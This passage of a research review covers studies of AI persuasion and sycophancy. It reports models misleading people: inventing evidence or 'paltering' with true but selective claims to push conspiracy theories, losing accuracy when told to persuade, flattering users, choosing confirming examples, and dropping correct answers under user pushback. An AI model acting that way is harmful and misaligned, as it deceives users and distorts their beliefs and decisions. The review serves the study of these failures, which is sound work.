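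GPT-4o: 1 ÷ 1.41 = 71%

GPT-4.5: 1 ÷ 1.52 = 66%

Both shares are below 79% but well within the 58% to 101% range from the conspiracy experiment. The message in that experiment also addressed each person's own reasons, which may have made it harder for a conversation to be more persuasive.

Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports that AI could make people's political views more moderate, but that conversations and highly customised messages worked no better than one basic argument. Hackenburg's team also found little benefit from customisation, as giving the AI information about the person increased its effect by less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Conversation probably helps in some settings, but the information an AI gives seems to matter more than the number of turns in the conversation.

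How long the change lasts seems to vary by topic. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect on political opinions remained. The effect on conspiracy beliefs in the 2024 study changed little over two months. People who change their minds about a tax will keep hearing arguments from both sides, but they may have little reason to return to a conspiracy belief once they have learned about the rod in the flag.

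### Trust in AI and the urge to argue back

People might also change their minds because they trust the AI, whatever evidence it gives. To test this, Costello and colleagues pooled their second experiment with the two from 2024. Before the conversations, people had rated their trust in new AI technologies from one to seven. For each extra point of trust, the conversation reduced belief by about 2.1 points more. But it still reduced belief by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust (one standard deviation below the average).

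The researchers could not assign trust at random, so people who trust AI may have been easier to persuade for other reasons. An experiment avoided this problem by varying whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. Conspiracy beliefs fell by similar amounts in both cases, a result also covered by the psychology news site PsyPost.

Geoff Tomaino and a colleague found that an AI can be more persuasive when people think they are talking to an AI rather than a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. People who thought they were talking to a person argued back more and used more words such as "but" and "however".

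Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with a machine. Arguing back makes people think of more reasons for their own view, which makes them harder to persuade. When the researchers told people that the AI was open to persuasion, people argued with it more and its persuasive advantage shrank. The advantage also disappeared when people received a message they couldn't answer.

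The findings might be consistent if people also argue less with a human expert than with an ordinary person. The human partner in the conspiracy experiment was an expert, so the experiment may not have detected a difference that would have appeared with an ordinary person.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people could be as persuasive as an AI if they had comparable evidence. But few people could recall enough evidence in a live conversation to address any theory a believer might name. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems persuaded people more reliably than human experts did, in experiments that included professional canvassers and world championship debaters.

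### The same method can promote false beliefs

If facts and arguments change people's minds, we might expect true beliefs to have an advantage. *Just the Facts* couldn't test this, because its AI always argued against the conspiracy theory. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans in which the AI argued for a conspiracy theory with some people and against it with others.

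Each person named a theory that they were unsure about. This gave the AI room to move them in either direction, whereas a firm believer starting at 95 could hardly become much surer. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

| Model and instructions | Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
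|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard model | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard model with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at promoting the theories as at arguing against them. One participant gave a rating of 49 to the claim that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. After a conversation in which the AI invented evidence, they rated it 99.

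People responded to claims that looked like evidence, and they could not practically check a dozen of them during the conversation. So the importance of facts in the earlier experiments doesn't show that people can tell good evidence from bad. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who received no feedback also did not reliably favour an AI that argued for the right answer.

The standard model's safeguards made little difference, but simply telling the AI to use accurate arguments cut the share of clearly false claims in its arguments for the theories from 22.8% to 5.9%, and belief rose less than half as much. In about 15% of the conversations with this instruction, the AI did not really argue for the theory, and often argued against it once it had begun to present accurate information. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations.

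In the remaining conversations, the AI did try to promote the theory, and it kept 64% of the standard model's effect. It could do this because statements that would each pass a fact-check can still mislead people, a tactic Costello and colleagues call "paltering." For example, an AI might truthfully say that governments have run secret medical experiments and that officials have lied about them, then leave the person to conclude that a particular vaccine is one of these experiments.

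The fourth experiment compared four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The researchers gave each one permission to invent evidence:

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually did not follow the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief in it fell. Among the other three models, the one that made the fewest false claims increased belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result suggests that an AI can mislead people effectively without making a false claim in every sentence.

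True beliefs did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. People also seemed more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by less than nine points, even though those models had increased people's private belief considerably.

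People who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction it argued, even when it was misleading them. People who used AI often were harder to persuade. In the first two experiments, people rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory, but a comparison that pools all four experiments suggests the opposite. People may find an AI more pleasant to talk to when it supports a theory they already find half-plausible.

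The researchers immediately told people that the AI had misled them, and used a second AI conversation to rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and finished 5.8 points below where it had started. The person whose belief about aircraft trails had reached 99 ended at 10. These results are encouraging, but the test was unusually favourable. Outside an experiment, users may never learn that the AI lied, or may learn it only after repeating its claims to friends. For good ethical reasons, the researchers did not leave anyone misled for a month to see how long the false beliefs would last.

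### More persuasion, less accuracy

In the conspiracy experiments, some of the AIs had permission to lie. Hackenburg and Tappin's experiments on British politics suggest that telling an AI to be persuasive can be enough to make it less accurate.

Researchers gave the AI eight sets of instructions, including telling stories, appealing to people's moral values and giving plenty of facts. Emphasizing facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the instructions, each additional claim that a fact-checker could check was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more opinion change.

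Accuracy fell at the same time. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had instructions to emphasise facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Accuracy fell similarly for GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining everything that had made an AI more persuasive would move opinions by 15.9 points. It would also make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation they studied.

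The inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became even less accurate but no more persuasive. An AI that tries to produce as many facts as possible may run out of solid ones and start using doubtful ones. If so, a company could make its assistant more accurate without making it much less persuasive. This is roughly what happened when the conspiracy researchers asked for accurate arguments against a theory.

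More facts may not always help. In *Just the Facts*, the AI with short replies made about 18 claims per conversation, compared with 26 for the standard AI. If each claim reduced belief by 0.3 points, the AI with short replies should have reduced belief by about 2.6 points less than the standard AI. Its estimated effect was instead 2.7 points larger, with a plausible range from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger. When someone has explained exactly why they believe something, the few most relevant facts may account for most of the effect. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on American political issues with 19,145 people and also reported results on fact-based instructions that contrast with Hackenburg's.

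### Comparing AI with public deliberation

Fact-checkers can tell whether someone has moved towards a false belief about the moon landings, but not whether that person should support a wealth tax. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose comparing how people's views change after AI conversations with how they change after deliberative polls.

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public first answers questions about policy proposals. They then receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups with others who may disagree, and question experts with competing views. Afterwards, they answer the same questions. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s.

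Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting, climate policy and chatbot design. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to discuss one of these subjects, or travel, with one of six AI models. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. Conversations about policy lasted an average of ten minutes.

Average opinion tended to move in the same direction after AI conversations as it had in the polls. The association was statistically significant for general political proposals and for those about chatbots, and the researchers found no such association among people who had discussed travel. However, only a quarter of participants discussed travel, so their averages were less precise and a real association would have been harder to detect.

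The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a zero-to-ten scale in the deliberative polls, but hardly changed after the AI conversations. People's opinions also became slightly more spread out after talking to an AI, though the increase was not reliably larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have agreed with people too readily, whereas people in a deliberative poll have to face others who disagree. They did not test this explanation.

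### How much of the change is noise?

After people discussed the general political proposals with an AI, their ratings differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.94 points. For the proposals about chatbots, the average difference was 1.30 points. These averages ignore direction, so a rise of one point and a fall of one point both count as a change of one point.

Some of this change would occur without any conversation. Few people have such a precise opinion of ranked-choice voting that they would give it exactly the same rating twice. If each rating varies randomly around a person's real opinion with a standard deviation of *s* points, and follows a bell curve, the average difference between two ratings is:

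average difference = 2*s* ÷ √π ≈ 1.13*s*

Random variation of 0.8 points would produce an average difference of about 0.9, even if nobody's opinion had changed. Hewitt and colleagues found larger changes in the policy conversations than in the travel conversations, so noise can't explain everything. But the 0.94 figure doesn't measure how much the AI changed people's minds.

Averaging helps with this problem when measuring whether a group has changed its views, because random rises and falls largely cancel out. About 255 people discussed each subject, which still leaves some error in the averages, and the polls have sampling error too. Such errors usually make two sets of results look less alike than they are, so the AI conversations may resemble the polls more closely than the measured association suggests.

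### Is deliberation a good standard?

Deliberative polls are attractive partly because people can accept the process without agreeing on the right answer. A supporter and an opponent of a wealth tax might both accept that balanced information and discussion with people who disagree are good reasons to change one's mind.

The standard also has weaknesses. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, and the facts may have changed since the poll. An AI could also tell people about a serious flaw in a proposal that the poll's participants never heard about, and their opinions might then move in the opposite direction from the poll for a good reason.

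Moving in the same direction isn't enough to show that people have thought well, either. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. They treat a missing or negative association with the polls as a warning that someone should investigate, but they don't make a perfect match the goal.

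The average change also doesn't show which people changed their minds. Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8. If everyone moves up by one point, the average rises from 5 to 6. It also rises to 6 if the second person moves from 4 to 8 and nobody else moves. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) introduces a measure that can distinguish these cases by checking whether a discussion changes who agrees with whom or moves everyone in parallel. Without a similar measure, *DeliberationBench* could rate an AI's effect as similar to a poll's even if the AI changed the minds of quite different people.

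The benchmark is more useful for spotting suspicious influence than for showing clarification. To test clarification, researchers could ask people to explain the best argument against their new position, or to say what evidence would change their minds again.

### When people discount an AI that disagrees

A University of Michigan study from September 2026 seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments. It found that people discounted an AI that disagreed with them but became surer of their views when it agreed. Stanford (2026) reports that agreement had a similar effect on people who asked for advice about personal disputes.

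But people in the conspiracy experiments discounted the AI too. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after a full conversation. If the AI's position was that the theory was definitely false, or zero on the scale, people moved less than a fifth of the way towards it:

(80.5 − 65.9) ÷ 80.5 = 18%

More than three quarters of the people who started on the "true" side of the scale did not cross to the other side. Even an effect that is very large for a ten-minute correction can leave most people disagreeing with the AI.

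The amount of evidence may also matter. When the AI in *Just the Facts* plainly disagreed with people but gave no evidence or reasoned argument, it had little effect. An assistant that replies "I don't think your manager dislikes you" gives the user with the dull tasks nothing new to consider. If it points out that the tasks began when a colleague went on leave, the user has a reason to reconsider, whatever they think of the assistant.

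People may also have better reason to discount an AI's opinion on some subjects than on others. Someone who has never read about the Apollo flag can learn a decisive fact from an assistant. But they know far more than the assistant about their own manager, and may be right to give its opinion of the manager little weight.

People can dislike a chatbot's disagreement and still engage with it. The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot challenged them enjoyed the conversation less and were less keen to use it again than those whose chatbot affirmed their views. But they wrote longer replies, explored their own thinking in more depth and felt that they had learned more. Feeling that they had learned more is weak evidence that their thinking became clearer,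 but the longer replies suggest that they did not simply dismiss the challenge.

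## What happens when the assistant agrees with the user

The AI in the conspiracy experiments disagreed with people because researchers had instructed it to. Without such instructions, assistants tend to side with the user. This becomes sycophancy when an assistant agrees with, praises or favours the user's view more than the evidence warrants. Agreeing with a user who is right or praising good work is not sycophancy.

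Suppose the user with the dull tasks writes, "I think my manager wants me to leave." A sycophantic reply might contain any of these parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Praise | "You're very good at reading people." |
| Agreement | "Yes, your manager is trying to push you out." |
| Evidence that fits the user's view | "Managers who want someone to leave often give them dull work." |

The sentence about what managers do may well be true, but it misleads by leaving out that managers also hand out dull work when a colleague is on leave. The user can dismiss a compliment, and they know the assistant has never met the manager. They will find it much harder to notice a fact that is missing from the reply.

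### Telling the parts apart

An assistant can flatter someone while disagreeing with them, or agree without flattery. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5. The reply "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5" contains both praise and sycophantic agreement. If it had given the answer as 6, it would have contained only praise.

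While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers can look in them for patterns that accompany a particular behaviour. Vennemeyer's team found separate patterns for praising the user, agreeing with a correct claim and agreeing with a false one. When they strengthened or weakened one pattern, that behaviour changed and the others stayed nearly the same. The team used openly available models and worked mostly with simple sums and facts, but the result suggests that training an assistant to stop flattering people could leave it just as likely to agree with their mistakes.

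Praise is harder to judge than agreement because the same words can be fair to one person and excessive to another. "Great job working through the problem!" suits a five-year-old who has done a simple sum, but not an engineer. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, therefore subtract the praise a person has earned from the praise they receive:

excess praise = praise given − praise warranted

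How much praise is warranted depends on how good the person's contribution is compared with what one would expect of them. If the reply gives less praise than is warranted, its excess praise counts as zero.

By this measure, 15.1% of GPT-5.4's replies and 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's contained excessive praise. The rate depended heavily on the subject. Claude's rate was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% when people gave their reasoning about a moral problem, where GPT-5.4's was 53.9%. Claude even replied that there was something interesting in the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance." Two experienced schoolteachers who judged some of the replies agreed only moderately with each other and less well with the researchers, so the exact rates depend partly on who is judging. But differences between judges are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one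 between chemistry and morals. Questions about a quarrel or a career are probably more like the moral problems than the chemistry questions.

The amount of praise people got from the career chatbot predicted none of the outcomes, so excessive praise may affect what people believe less than it seems to.

Assistants also adapt their evidence to the user. In tests with simulated users of different political views, *AI Pandering* found that chatbots recommended different news sources to each side and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60% to 90% of the conversations.

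Another way to detect sycophancy is to describe the same quarrel to the assistant from each side. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did this with 1,591 quarrels. With no special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini told each side it was not at fault in 25% of the quarrels. These were not all mistakes, because in some quarrels nobody is to blame. When the researchers instructed the model to agree with users, it did so in 63% of the same quarrels.

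### How true examples can lead to a false belief

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show that a sycophantic assistant could mislead even people who weigh every piece of evidence correctly. Their analysis uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. People might also believe a sycophantic assistant because they enjoy being right, but the result doesn't depend on that.

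Suppose a hidden rule determines which sets of three numbers are allowed. The user guesses a rule that would allow only 10 sets, but the true rule allows 100, including those 10. For simplicity, assume the user considers only these two rules and gives their own a 20% chance. The odds on their rule are 20 to 80, or 0.25.

The user tells the assistant about the hunch, and the assistant replies with an example that fits it. If the user's rule were true, the chance of getting that particular example would be 1 in 10. Under the broader rule it would be 1 in 100. The example therefore seems ten times as likely if the user is right, and Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by ten. The same happens with a second example:

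After one example: 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, which is a probability of 2.5 ÷ 3.5 = 71%

After two examples: 2.5 × 10 = 25, which is a probability of 25 ÷ 26 = 96%

The user is now almost certain of a rule that is wrong. Both examples were allowed, and the user's arithmetic was correct, but they wrongly assumed that the assistant had picked from everything the true rule allows. It had picked from the 10 sets that fitted their hunch, and would have done so whichever rule was true. A user who knew this would stay at 20%, because the example had a 1 in 10 chance under either rule.

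An unbiased assistant would pick its example at random from all 100 allowed sets. Nine times in ten, the user's rule would forbid that example, and a single such example would prove the user wrong. Otherwise the example would fit the rule and the user's confidence would rise to 71%, but the chance of two fitting examples in a row is 1 in 100.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that a group of such users would learn nothing on average. For example, in a group of 100 people who all give the narrow rule a 20% chance and the broad rule 80%, 20 name the narrow rule to the assistant and 80 name the broad one. Each person gets an example drawn from the rule they named. Of the 80 who named the broad rule, eight get an example that also fits the narrow rule, and 72 get one that rules it out. Those eight and the 20 who named the narrow rule all rise to 71.4% on the narrow rule, while the other 72 fall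 to zero. The average belief in the narrow rule is 28 × 71.4% ÷ 100, which is still 20%. If the assistant had drawn every example from the true rule, the average would have fallen to about 7%.

The same could happen in the conversation about the manager. If the assistant responds to the user's suspicion with a list of typical signs of a hostile manager, the user may recognise a few and count each one as separate evidence. But the assistant gave the list because the user voiced the suspicion, and it would have given much the same list if the manager thought highly of the user.

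### Testing the account with a number game

To test this on people, Batista and Griffiths adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, participants gave their guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and received another set of numbers from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1.

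The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the chatbot. These are the results for four of them:

| How the chatbot chose its examples | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked (the default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

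People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. The default chatbot's users became slightly more confident in their guesses, although about 94% of their final guesses were wrong. Their results were very close to those of people who used the chatbot instructed to confirm what they thought.

The fifth chatbot had instructions to praise people enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but none about choosing examples. With this chatbot, 11.8% of users found the rule, which is more than with the default chatbot, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The result gives no sign that the praise itself did harm.

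Showing people examples that contradicted their guesses worked less well than showing them random examples. One possible reason is that an example such as 2-8-14 rules out "increases by two" but still fits "increasing even numbers", which is also wrong. A random example might not increase, which would rule out both guesses. An assistant that always disagrees still chooses its evidence based on the user's opinion.

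The researchers had not set out to test whether random examples worked better than contradictory ones or than the default chatbot, though the gap with the default chatbot is too large to plausibly be chance. About 16% of people given random examples never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guesses. This uneven dropout could have altered the averages but can't explain a difference of more than 60 points.

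The bigger question is how much we can learn about ordinary conversations from a number game. In Wason's original task, people proposed their own sets of numbers and learned whether each one fitted the rule. In this study, participants could only receive examples, whereas someone talking to a real assistant can ask, "What would show that I'm wrong?" The chatbot also offered almost nothing but examples, while a typical assistant would explain things and mention some opposing points. Most people finished the game in about five minutes and had no stake in the answer.

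Batista and Griffiths point out that the default chatbot may have interpreted a stated guess as a request to illustrate that guess, rather than as a cue to please the user. That interpretation would be reasonable in many conversations, but the user would still be misled.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 AI models approve of what users have done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had decided that every one of these writers was at fault. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

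The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read a single AI reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Both experiments used seven-point scales, and these were the differences between people whose AI took their side and people whose AI did not:

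| | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that they had been in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

These figures are harder to interpret than they look. In the conversations about real conflicts, one version of GPT-4o was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and unacceptable. No control group discussed an unrelated topic or skipped the conversation, and people rated themselves only afterwards. So the agreeable AI may have made people more self-righteous, the critical AI may have made them less so, or both.

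The study later appeared in *Science* with more than 2,400 participants. In that version, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the comparison AI was told to be critical but polite. This makes for a fairer comparison than a harsh AI would, but the comparison AI still criticised people.

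Cheng and colleagues checked that their agreeable AI approved of users' actions about as often as commercial assistants do. Their results are therefore good evidence that people would see a quarrel differently if assistants criticised them more. The results can't show whether asking an ordinary assistant is worse than asking nobody. No one heard the other person's side of the real conflicts, so it is also impossible to know which participants should have apologised.

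The AI's choice of evidence may explain part of the difference. The agreeable version was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider their point of view. Suppose a host is annoyed that a friend left their party early. A reply about how much work the host put into the party could be kind and true without raising the possibility that the friend felt ill.

### Political opinions with a control group

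Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, used a design that comes closer to separating the effects of agreement and criticism. Across three experiments, 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the four groups in the first experiment:

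- a chatbot with instructions to validate the person's views
- a chatbot with instructions to question them
- a chatbot with no special instructions
- a chatbot that talked about owning cats and dogs, as a control

The validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty, while the questioning one did the opposite. People who talked to the validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

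The third experiment tested whether people responded to the facts or the friendliness. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or opposed the person's view, and others validated or disagreed with the person without giving facts. Attitudes became more extreme mainly because of the one-sided facts, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the number game. It also fits the conspiracy experiments, where an AI that gave no facts or reasoned arguments had little effect.

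According to a summary of these experiments by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, the chatbot without special instructions, which matters most for ordinary users, had no detectable effect on political attitudes. The shifts came from chatbots that researchers had made more agreeable or more critical.

### Thirty decisions, with and without an AI

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked whether an ordinary assistant pushes people further in the direction they already favour. In their experiment, 1,510 Americans each made 10 decisions from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings or estimating a tax bill.

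In one task, people had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount they sent would double, but there was a 10% chance of it being lost. Participants first said whether they were leaning towards sending little or a lot. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide straight away, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one instructed to help them feel confident about their leaning. The conversations lasted two and a half to four minutes.

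If agreement pushes people to extremes, those leaning towards sending a lot should send even more after talking to the chatbot, and those leaning towards sending little should send even less. The gap between the two groups would then grow. Across all the tasks, it shrank:

| Condition | Share of the AI's arguments that supported the person's leaning | Gap between people with opposite leanings (standard deviations) |
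|---|---|---|
| No conversation | | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving about 1.6 arguments for the user's view for every one against it. People with opposite leanings still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together, about a fifth of the original gap. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was almost the same as with no conversation.

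The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though many of the individual results were too uncertain to support firm conclusions. Conlon and Schwardmann found no type of task where the ordinary chatbot widened the gap on average, including those that involved moral questions. However, 82% of the 249 researchers who predicted the result thought a sycophantic chatbot would push people apart.

### Why a flattering adviser can still be useful

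Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people get useful information from the chatbot and discount the flattery because they expect it. They describe this in a mathematical model, and some invented numbers for the $3 task show how it works.

Suppose one person is inclined to send $2.40 and another $0.60, so they are $1.80 apart. The chatbot's honest estimate of the best amount is $1.50, but it shifts its advice by 30 cents towards the amount the user prefers. It recommends $1.80 to the generous person and $1.20 to the other. If both people expect a 30-cent shift, they can each work out that the honest estimate is $1.50. If each then moves halfway to that figure, they end up at $1.95 and $1.05, which are 90 cents apart.

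If the chatbot instead shifts its advice by 60 cents but people still allow for only 30, they take its honest estimates to be $1.80 and $1.20. They move halfway towards those estimates and end up at $2.10 and $0.90. They are still closer together than they were, but the gap is now $1.20. The same would happen with a 30-cent shift if people made no allowance for it.

Several results fit this account. On tasks with a correct answer, people were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate after talking to the ordinary chatbot. Their choices moved closer together when the chatbot gave more facts or a larger share of opposing arguments. People who used AI at least weekly also moved closer together than those who used it less, perhaps because they had learned what to expect from it.

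Arguments for and against a person's leaning were linked about equally strongly to their final choice. The replies contained more supporting arguments, so people with different leanings should have moved further apart if they took every argument at face value. They didn't. They may have discounted some of the support because they expected flattery, but the facts in the replies could also have kept them from moving apart. The experiment did not ask people how much flattery they expected, so the discounting explanation remains a guess.

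Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for signs that the conversation had helped by giving people time to think. People who talked for longer did not moderate their choices more, and neither did people whose chatbot asked more questions.

The finding about time is weaker than it seems because all the conversations lasted between two and a half and four minutes, a difference of 90 seconds at most. People in the control group moved straight on to their decision, and three minutes of thinking might have moderated their choices too. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no group that spent those minutes thinking or writing alone. Thinking time would not explain the whole result, though, because people talked to the more sycophantic chatbot under the same time limits and the gap hardly shrank.

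### Why the studies seem to disagree

The experiments compared their agreeable AIs with quite different things:

| Experiment | Agreeable AI | Comparison | What happened with the agreeable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number game | Default chatbot | Random examples | Fewer people found the rule |
| Personal conflicts | AI with instructions to take the user's side | AI with instructions to criticise the user | People felt more in the right |
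| Political opinions | AI with instructions to validate | Conversation about pets | Attitudes became more extreme |
| Thirty decisions | Ordinary chatbot | No conversation | People with opposite leanings moved closer |

The results on personal conflicts and on the thirty decisions can both be right. Cheng and colleagues compared more agreement with less. The nearest equivalent in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the comparison between the more sycophantic chatbot and the ordinary one, where the gap was 0.18 standard deviations wider with more sycophancy. In both experiments, people stayed closer to their original position when the AI agreed with them more. Conlon and Schwardmann also included a group that had no conversation, and the comparison with that group shows that an ordinary amount of agreement can leave people less set in their position than no advice.

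The conflict with the political experiments is clearer. A chatbot told to validate users made their political attitudes more extreme than a chat about pets did, but the more sycophantic chatbot in the thirty decisions didn't widen the gap compared with no conversation. That chatbot still gave opposing arguments 23% of the time, and the political one may have given fewer. People may also respond differently when choosing how much money to send than when defending a view on abortion they have held for years. None of the experiments varied these features separately, so it is unclear which of them matters.

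Another difference is how much the assistant knows. In the thirty decisions, the opening message described the whole problem, so the chatbot could work out a good answer even if it adjusted that answer to favour the user. In a personal conflict, the assistant hears only one side. If the host never mentions ignoring their friend all evening, even an impartial assistant can't bring it up. Discounting the flattery doesn't give the user the missing information. In the example with the hidden rule, the user who saw through the assistant's choice of examples avoided false certainty but stayed at 20%, no closer to the true rule.

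Higher confidence isn't a reliable sign that a conversation has helped. People became more confident with the default chatbot in the number game, where almost everyone was wrong. They also became more confident with the ordinary chatbot in the thirty decisions, where they became more accurate on the tasks with a correct answer.

Researchers could learn more by having people with a real conflict talk to an ordinary assistant, an agreeable one, a critical one or none at all, and asking for their views before and after. Hearing from the other person in the conflict would also show whose account had become more accurate.

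### Agreeable in manner, persuasive in content

An assistant can sound as if it agrees with people while arguing for a different view. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues studied this in spoken conversations in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026). They asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on an 11-point scale. Some then talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded a short statement of their own views.

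One version of the AI, instructed to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, moved people 0.96 points in that direction compared with the control group. A version with the opposite instructions moved people 0.38 points the other way. A version with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", although a language model that coded the transcripts found it sycophantic in 98% of its conversations. If it had only reflected people's opinions back to them, it should have pushed people with opposite views in opposite directions.

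When the AI was sycophantic, people enjoyed the conversation more, found the AI more persuasive and felt that it shared their views. But sycophancy was not associated with how much their opinions changed, or with whether they became more committed to their original side.

This is weaker evidence than the opinion shifts because the researchers did not assign sycophancy at random. Even when the AI had a position to defend, only about 13% of its conversations were free of sycophancy, which left little to compare the rest with. The coding also counted softened disagreement as sycophantic, so a conversation labeled sycophantic could still contain strong arguments against the user. The results fit those of Rathje and colleagues, who found that facts changed attitudes and validation made the conversation pleasant, but they can't establish that agreement has no effect on opinions.

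### Do people want an assistant that agrees with them?

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the quality of the agreeable AI's replies about 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Many described it as fair or objective, but just as many said this about the critical AI. In the political experiments, however, people regarded the validating chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased.

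These studies compared agreeable AIs with critical ones, so they don't show whether people want more agreement than ordinary assistants already give. Naveed and Fain tested this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one had instructions to be objective, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, including a four-day working week, with one of these versions.

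People rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.76 with the objective version and 4.41 with the ordinary one. But the sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants even found the more sycophantic chatbot very slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

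These results suggest that people dislike being challenged but gain little from assistants more agreeable than current ones. Companies may already have found roughly the level of agreement people like. Conlon and Schwardmann ran their tasks on 102 other models from 17 companies, and every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones, with no clear trend after 2024.

The level of agreement people like makes an assistant less accurate when users push back. Naveed and Fain asked each version questions with known answers and then had a simulated user keep insisting on a wrong answer. At the end, the objective version was right 82% of the time and the ordinary version 60%, though the two were about equally accurate when nobody pushed back. A company that trains its assistant on users' ratings could therefore make it less reliable without any user asking for that or noticing.

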